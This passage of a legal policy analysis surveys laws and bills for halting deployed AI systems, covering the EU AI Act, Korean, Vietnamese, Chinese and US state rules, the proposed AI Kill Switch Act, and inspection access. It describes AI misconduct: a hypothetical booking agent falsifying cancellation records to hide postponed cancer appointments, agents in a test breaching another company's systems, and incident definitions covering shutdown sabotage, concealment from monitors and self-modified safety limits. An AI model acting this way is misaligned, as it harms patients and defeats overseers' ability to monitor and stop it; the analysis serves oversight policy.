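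Article 93 is strangely loose about when the Commission can restrict or recall a model. The measure need only be "necessary and appropriate", whereas the less drastic step of requiring a company to reduce a model's risks also depends on an evaluation having raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. A court would presumably require evidence for a restriction or recall too, but a company facing an order could reasonably complain that the text leaves unclear what the Commission has to show.

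The Act also leaves unclear what recalling a model means, because it defines recall only for AI systems. This may matter little for a model that runs on its provider's own servers. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use" on the EU market, and a provider arguably supplies the model for use each time it answers a hospital's request. If so, an order to restrict the model's availability would be enough to cut off the hospital's agent while it was running. The order would not affect published weights that the hospital had already downloaded.

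Article 93 is the EU's strongest power in force to stop frontier models. Using it to stop one booking agent would be far out of proportion, because it could remove the model for every customer in the EU.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has had something closer to an emergency order since 2020. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to the developer, the service provider or the user, who must comply unless there is good cause not to. The agency can make the request without finishing an investigation or showing that anyone has broken a rule.

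But nobody has to build the shutdown function. The science minister may publish details of how it should work and recommend that companies adopt it. A company that ignored the recommendation could then receive a request to activate a function it doesn't have, and it might argue that not having one is good cause for not complying.

Perez also objects that the power is spread across the whole central government with no institution to support it, and he doubts that it could handle a real emergency. Spreading the power may have one advantage, because a health ministry is more likely than a technology regulator to hear about postponed cancer appointments, though the ministry would still have to find out which company to contact.

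Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds little power to stop AI systems. After an investigation, the science minister may order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties. The Act mentions the older emergency shutdown only in a provision on funding research into how to implement it.

Article 12 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report what happened. The competent state agency can require a temporary suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail in its duties. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibilities in any national law he examined.

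Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law applies only after a serious incident. Article 35 allows action before one, but only against systems that were already running when the law took effect. While these systems are being brought into compliance, the authority may have them suspended or terminated if it determines that they risk causing serious harm. This transition period lasts eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance, and twelve months elsewhere. Based on the unofficial English translation that Perez uses, Vietnam's clearest power to act before harm occurs will therefore expire in 2027.

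China's rules mainly serve to control information. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Measures in force since July 2026 apply a similar scheme to AI services that imitate human companionship. They also require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Perez found no other law in force that requires evidence to be preserved after a stop.

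In the case of the cancer appointments, a Korean agency could act if it judged that the delays put lives in imminent danger. Under Article 12, a Vietnamese agency could act only after a serious incident, although Article 35 might let it act sooner if the hospital had been using the AI agent since before March 2026. Chinese regulators could act only if their measures had been breached, and bad scheduling isn't clearly a breach.

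### Why California and New York receive reports and cannot halt anything

In 2025 California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover frontier models and require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Perez thinks the definition is workable. The definition includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

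California gives developers fifteen days to report to its Office of Emergency Services, while New York gives them seventy-two hours to report to an office within its Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require disclosure within twenty-four hours to an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police.

Neither law specifies what the official who receives the report must do next. In Hohfeld's terms, the state has a claim to information but no power to impose a duty to stop on the developer. The penalties are for failing to report, so a developer that files an accurate report on time and leaves the model running has met its reporting duty. SB 53 provides for injunctions only as a remedy for whistleblowers. California seems to have left out a power to order a stop deliberately, since the governor had vetoed SB 1047, which included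 a shutdown requirement, the year before.

A report can still be valuable. With an early report during the July intrusion, officials would have known which company to call, and they might have found a power to act under another law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. However, Perez cites the legal commentators Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who argue that state agencies may lack the authority, resources and expertise to do much with what they learn.

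The closest thing to a binding stop in American AI law is a rule about labelling AI-generated content. Under California's AI Transparency Act, operative since August 2026, providers must enable their systems to mark generated content as AI-made. If a provider learns that a licensee has modified a system so that it can no longer add the mark, the provider must revoke the licence within ninety-six hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Californian providers have no comparable duty when a model deceives its developer.

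### Seven instruments out of forty

The labelling law is one of the seven instruments with a binding stopping requirement. The others are the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's law. Perez counts three kinds of requirement:

- a public authority's power to order a halt
- a private party's duty to carry one out
- a duty to build in the capacity

Only the EU Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law reach a system in operation.

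The total of forty entries slightly understates how much the law requires. It includes thirteen similar American statutes on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting these as one entry reduces the total to twenty-eight. Several of the remaining entries are company policies, technical standards or statements of principle, which can't legally bind anyone. Seven of the sixteen national and regional entries have a binding requirement.

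However, Perez uses a broad count. He includes Korea's power to order an end to a violation, because compliance might require a company to stop providing its system. He also includes laws that have passed but do not yet apply, which matters most for the EU.

The survey covers only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. It leaves out, for example, vehicle codes under which a regulator may take a self-driving car off the road, and the export-control law behind the June order. Governments may therefore still be able to stop an AI system even if the count is low. But an official who needs to act quickly may have to use a power that legislators designed for something else, and the resulting order may be poorly suited to the danger.

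The gaps in the seven laws are more serious than their small number. Perez found no instrument in force that covers the servers a deployment runs on, the chips or the power supply, which are three of the six places he identifies for halting an agent. None of the seven laws provides for a halt at several places at once or specifies who may authorise a restart.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

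Where no law applies, the companies' own safety policies are often the only rules. They mostly concern what a company will do before it releases a model. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest risk level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model from release. Perez found nothing in either about stopping a model already in use.

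Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard comes closer by requiring that the people who oversee a system be able to understand when and how to interrupt it. But it qualifies this duty with "when possible", and it doesn't require developers to build a way to interrupt the system.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary. Companies that sign it commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself whether they are. The code has some legal weight because the Commission must take these commitments into account when it sets a fine.

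A company can easily change its promises, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic used to pledge in the policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.4, dated 8 July, describes three scenarios for competitors' behaviour, and in two of them Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Perez notes that it does not deal with stopping a model that is already running.

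The change is defensible, since one company's pause may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a pledge that depends on a comfortable lead stops applying when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic could make the change alone because the pledge was its own policy, and no regulator or customer had a right to hold it to the old version.

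## What would the American kill-switch proposals add?

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed, would add a federal power to order a company to stop a powerful AI system after a serious incident. No American law written for AI contains such a power today. Two other proposals are more modest. One would make companies build an off switch but let them decide when to use it, and the other would help organisations track the agents on their networks.

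### California's first attempt

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and any versions derived from it, but only where the developer controlled them, so the duty didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded.

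The bill would have required operators of computing clusters, as well as developers, to have a way to shut systems down. If a customer rented enough computing power to train one of these models, the operator would have had to be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

Developers would have set out in advance when they would use the switch. When shutting down a model, they would also have had to consider, as appropriate, whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law, but no official could have ordered a shutdown on the spot.

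In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the federal bill of 2026, which also uses cost to determine which systems it covers.

### Which companies the federal bill covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A system is covered only if a company operates it, offers it to others through an online service or similar means, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

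A hospital that uses a booking agent would therefore have no duties under the bill, and neither would a small firm that built the agent on someone else's frontier model. The company that runs the model probably would have duties. If that company had to switch the model off, the hospital's agent would stop working too.

The revenue test, which counts the previous year's income from "such technology", is badly drafted. If that phrase means each model separately, even the largest developer would be exempt for a new model until at least the following January, when a newer model may already have replaced it. A court might instead add up the income from all of a company's covered systems, but the text should make this clear.

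Both thresholds are starting values. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. It would have to consider, among other things, the burden on small businesses, national security needs and how developers make their weights available.

Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect models with published weights, according to an article on his office's website, but the bill's text contains no such exemption. A company that published a model's weights and earned $500 million from running the model for customers would seem to be covered. It could shut down its own service, but not the copies on other people's machines.

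### What the companies would have to build

Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to write a rule requiring each company to be able to:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

The ability to suspend particular users could prevent much of the disruption to everyone else. The bill doesn't mention nationality, but a company with finer controls over who uses a model, and for what, would be better able to carry out a narrow order than Anthropic was in June.

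Under the bill, Homeland Security would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as reducing a model's computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model, but it could decide against them. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* overstates the bill by listing some of these measures, including the first two, among its requirements.

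The department would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. That is three months after the deadline for the binding rule, so companies might have to build the switch before the standards came out.

Unlike SB 1047, the federal bill doesn't mention training runs and puts no separate duty on companies that rent out computing power. The company that offers the model would hold the required switch.

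### What counts as an incident

Homeland Security could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
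- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights

Only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm, although Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that the department could act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The department could therefore act early, but its power would also be much wider than one would expect from the figures of ten deaths and $100 million. An agent that tried to keep a clinic's calendar full to the detriment of cancer patients might meet the last definition, although few people would call that a national emergency.

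Proving an incident could also be difficult. False log entries are good evidence that a system concealed an action, but it is far less clear what would prove that a model had an intention or concealed one.

Yet the definition probably excludes the summer's two main events. In June, someone demonstrated a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, but no model resisted a shutdown, hid anything or caused the specified damage. Homeland Security would have struggled to classify that as a covered incident, so the Commerce Department would still have needed its export-control powers.

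The bill may not cover the July intrusion into Hugging Face, for a different reason. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers could argue that the test ended once the agents reached another company's computers, but the bill's wording gives that argument little support.

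This gap is strange because Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in response to OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The timing may explain it, since the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The drafters had probably written the exclusion before they knew about the case.

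Some exclusion for testing makes sense, because developers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving, and without an exclusion every successful safety test could become a reportable incident. But Congress could limit the exclusion to tests that stay contained, which would make the bill much more likely to cover a repeat of the July intrusion.

### One order, hour by hour

Suppose a large company's model runs booking agents at 300 American hospitals. The agents start recording appointments they postpone as patient cancellations, so the company's monitoring software finds nothing unusual. A clerk at one hospital phones some of the patients and learns that they never cancelled. The agents have concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, which is a covered incident even if nobody has been hurt yet.

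| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| The day before | The hospital alerts the company, which finds the false records and phones Homeland Security that afternoon |
| Hour 0 | After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Homeland Security Secretary orders the company to suspend every account that uses the model for medical bookings |
| Hour 2 | The company suspends the accounts, and hospital staff go back to the telephone |
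| Hour 4 | The company has saved the weights and operating records and notified the hospitals; it confirms to the department that it has complied |
| Hour 5 | The department starts checking this through an audit, operating data or a visit |
| Hour 47 | The company petitions for reconsideration, arguing that only the newest version of the model falsifies records; the order stays in force |
| Day 7 | Five days after the petition, the Secretary has not replied, so the petition fails |
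| Day 60 | The company's time to seek review in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit runs out |

The order works quickly in this example because the company called at once. The bill would give the company fifteen days to report the incident, as California's SB 53 generally does. Homeland Security could act sooner if it learned of the incident from someone else, such as the hospital.

The company has only 48 hours to petition the department, but it has sixty days to file its case in court. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. Nothing in the text requires the company to petition the department first, so it could go to court on the first day and ask the judges to suspend the order while they consider the case. The bill doesn't mention such a suspension, though federal appeals courts can generally grant one.

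Some of these steps would fill gaps in the laws already in force. Unlike the EU AI Act, the bill requires the company to confirm that it has carried out the order and the department to verify this. The company must also preserve the weights, so the model could still be investigated and possibly restarted after a full shutdown. But the bill has no procedure for authorising a restart and puts no time limit on the order.

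The federal bill also omits an important SB 1047 safeguard from its emergency orders. The California bill would have made developers consider the effect on critical infrastructure when they shut a model down. The federal bill requires Homeland Security to consider this when it writes the general rule, but an emergency order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Read literally, that standard leaves out the damage the shutdown itself might do. A sensible Secretary would ask what happens to 300 hospitals when their booking systems go down, but the law should require the Secretary to consider such effects.

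### Fines and faulty switches

The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the bill's ordinary duties and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would first have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

A company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would quickly ruin it. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in $20 million in about three and a half hours, and might decide that keeping a profitable model online for another week was worth the money. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue, and such a company might fear a court order more than the fine.

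A larger problem is the clause on minor violations, under which a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a missing entry in a report, but the clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency because of a software fault could apparently repair it four weeks later and owe nothing. Homeland Security would want to test the switches beforehand, but the bill doesn't expressly require regular drills.

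The bill would impose fines for breaches of the duties to build the switch, report incidents and obey orders. It has no rule making developers legally responsible for harm that their software causes, although FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) described it that way. Patients harmed by a delayed appointment would have to rely on other law.

### Two emergency buttons and an inventory of agents

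Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, agrees that advanced models need an off switch but doesn't want the government to control it. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it, and the government would have no power to force a shutdown.

Kennedy tried to pass the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026), Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. The headline is a little misleading because the Senate never voted on the bill itself.

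Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House. ITPro treats the two as separate bills. Even if the two bills have the same aims, both chambers would have to pass the same text before either could become law.

The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with a step before shutdown, since nobody can stop an agent they don't know about. It was introduced on 9 September, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology one year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), these would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do, ways to verify their actions, and a continuously updated inventory of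 every agent an organisation runs.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Federal civilian agencies would apply them in their own security programmes. A hospital that adopted them would know which agents could change its bookings and have reliable records of the changes, but it would gain no new right to make a provider stop anything.

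An inventory and reliable logs might have helped OpenAI trace the July intrusion to its own test sooner. Neither version of an off switch would have done that. The most modest bill may therefore come closest to addressing the problem Congress was reacting to, although its voluntary standards would help only if OpenAI chose to follow them.

### The arguments for and against a switch

The best argument for the AI Kill Switch Act is that companies should not discover during an emergency that they can't shut down their own systems. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a supporter argues that no law currently guarantees that they can, which seems right for American law. Lieu also wants the federal government to have clear authority and a clear process. The June order against Anthropic, which relied on export controls, supports his case.

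Another supporter predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. That may be true, but it is a weak reason for a law, because companies would then have a good commercial reason to build the switch anyway.

Paul objected that Kennedy's bill was an open-ended mandate that could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. Lieu and Moran's thresholds largely address this, since a doctor's practice would have none of the duties. But the practice could still lose its software if the model it runs on has to stop.

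Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, speaking about businesses generally, told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if someone triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. The bill partly addresses this by requiring orders to be proportionate and letting the department suspend some users rather than all. But its standards for what counts as an incident are vague, and the department need only consider requiring backup systems.

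Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, doubts that anyone could find every copy of an AI system running on phones, laptops and company networks, and the bill provides no way to do so.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argues that a kill switch is "not enough" and would prefer continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle. The bill refers to monitoring mechanisms in two of its four definitions but never requires a company to have one, which is a serious weakness. The fifteen-day reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitored its systems poorly would have less to report. Requiring both monitoring and a switch would meet Gates's objection and preserve the bill's main purpose.

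Newsom's worry about false security also remains. Homeland Security could lower the thresholds as cheaper models became more dangerous. Until it did, people might assume that the government could stop any dangerous AI system, when its authority covered only the largest systems of a few companies.

### Prospects in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, lists supporters from both parties as of early October, but no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

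Waiting may not hurt the bill's chances. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold both chambers from January. House Democrats have elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because they want to keep the subject in their own committees, so committees could still fight over who handles the bill.

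Congress also has to decide how much power to leave states to regulate AI. The AI Kill Switch Act does not displace state law. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on overseeing frontier models, was introduced with a provision that would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations in areas such as third-party audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would let states keep more protective laws. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than the federal rules, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

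## What must inspection reach, and who may inspect?

An official who wants to stop an AI system needs evidence that something is wrong with it. The developer usually holds most of that evidence and loses money when the system stops. In the example of the 300 hospitals, Homeland Security would have had no reason to use its authority if the company had kept quiet about the false records.

Perez therefore argues that supervising authorities and independent evaluators need enforceable access to the evidence behind a stop. A developer's own account may not be enough, even when it is honest. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The models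 may still have been safe, but a regulator with only the report couldn't have known.

### What each level of access reveals

The table lists levels of access roughly in order of how much they intrude on the developer, using the hospital's booking agent as the example.

| Access to | What an inspector could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the provider says it tested and which risks it accepts | Whatever the provider left out |
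| The model, through queries | How it responds to cases the inspector invents | How the agent behaves in a real clinic |
| Internal test results | Faults the provider already knows about | Faults nobody looked for |
| Logs | Which appointments the agent moved, and when | Actions the software recorded falsely or not at all |
| Weights | What happens inside the model as it works, and how changing it affects its behaviour | The purpose of much of that activity, which researchers can only partly interpret |
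| Staff | Doubts and near misses that nobody wrote down | What staff don't know or won't say |
| Premises | Whether the controls exist and people use them | Anything running elsewhere |

More intrusive access isn't always more useful. To find out why the agent postponed cancer appointments, an inspector would start with the hospital's logs and might never need the model's weights. But logs of ordinary bookings would be little help in finding out whether the model could break into other computers.

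Anyone with an account can query a public model, but *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found that independent evaluators lacked legal protection. Many didn't report the flaws they found, or told only one of the affected developers. A model may also behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it.

Access inside a company can reveal much more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. METR's *Updates* also describes two three-week exercises in which researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. At both companies, the researchers found new vulnerabilities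 that nobody could have found by reading a safety report or chatting with a public model.

Inspectors also need time and staff, and a legal right to the logs would be worth little to a regulator without enough people to read them. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion but needed six, spread over three visits. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

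### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has broad legal powers to inspect frontier models. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require a model's provider to hand over documents and information. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose and the information it wants (European Commission, *Article 91*). The AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026, asking more than 30 providers about their security and copyright practices, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

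If a provider's answers aren't enough to judge whether it is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. For these evaluations, *Article 92* of the Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out how far this access can go. The Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may also ask for every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch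 off logging of the evaluators' activity, presumably to keep it from learning the tests and preparing the model for them.

A provider that refuses access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it has finished investigating. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence so far indicates a breach. The Commission therefore could not use this power against a dangerous model whose provider appears to have obeyed every rule.

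Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions entering premises or interviewing staff. The AI Office has a secure whistleblower tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but it only provides inside information if someone chooses to come forward. The Commission has stronger powers in other fields. In December 2025, it inspected the online marketplace Temu in Ireland without notice under EU rules on foreign subsidies, according to the law firm Sorainen. A frontier developer instead receives a decision setting out the access required and a deadline, which gives it time to prepare.

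National authorities have different powers over AI systems. Under Article 74, they can obtain the documentation and training data of a high-risk system. They can see its source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. These powers will matter more once the postponed high-risk rules apply. But the EU's general product rules, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, already allow unannounced visits. In this respect, an authority examining the hospital's booking agent may have a stronger power than the Commission does when evaluating the model inside the agent.

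### American audits and agreements

The US government mostly inspects frontier models by agreement. Perez traces the arrangement to August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, took these over, and by May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined. An executive order in June 2026 addressed the risks of frontier models, but its section on them states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Officials may therefore learn a great deal about a model, but their access depends on the developer's continued agreement.

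Some states want audits instead. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which would give outsiders a regular look at how a developer runs its controls. But a yearly audit is a poor way to catch a sudden danger. In June, the government issued its order against Claude Fable 5 only three days after the model's public release.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and it originally offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Certification like SB 813's should come with oversight like AB 1405's, because a developer that can gain legal protection from a certificate has a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

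The federal FRONTIER Act would also bring in outside experts to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the bill would create a market for independent verification and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That would help with a shortage of outside experts, since most of the expertise is inside the companies. But if developers pick and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers would also have an incentive to be easy to work with.

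The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, leaves that choice to the companies. The one-page document has four layers, set out in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

- controls on models during training and deployment, including against hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
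- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

The Accord doesn't name a government auditor or a method of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards among themselves. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that hired a weak auditor, or none, would break its promise without breaking the law.

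When voluntary arrangements fail, the state can sue. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can force a company to produce documents and make its staff testify. These powers reach further than any audit, but courts usually use them long after somebody should have stopped the system.

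### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee level" access.

The negotiations were harder than the announcements suggested. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

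Anthropic's 15 October agreement with METR gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but can't veto them. METR may dispute the redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

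Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. Those in the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its embedded assessment pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the pilot as an independent check on the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine alignment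 and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

Several researchers objected that this wasn't the access Altman had promised. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, and Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

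Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair. OpenAI has allowed some potentially valuable studies, but an evaluator who can speak only to approved staff is less likely to hear about a problem that management doesn't know about or would rather not discuss.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't remove them, whereas Anthropic invited METR. In Hohfeld's terms, a bank supervisor has a power, while METR has a permission and whatever rights its contract provides.

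### How far can American law compel inspection?

Anthropic consented to METR's presence, so the arrangement raises few constitutional questions. A law that forced a company to admit inspectors would raise several, starting with trade secrets.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to the government using and disclosing safety data the company had submitted to register its products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. But Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after the law gave notice that the government might disclose them. An AI inspection law should therefore specify from the start what officials may do with the information they collect.

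Congress couldn't rely on a warning alone, though. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could make growers give up property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their dangers. A law requiring developers to reveal dangerous capabilities would fit that description better than one requiring them to publish their training methods.

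Entering a company's premises raises a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but said an inspector could get a warrant without evidence of a specific violation by showing that the business had been chosen under a neutral inspection plan. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company first, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

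Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allowed police to inspect a Brooklyn vehicle-dismantling yard without a warrant because the state had a substantial interest in preventing car theft, surprise inspections served that interest, and the statute limited when, where and what officers could inspect. Frontier AI probably doesn't qualify now. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards) and refused to add hotels, even though cities had long regulated them.

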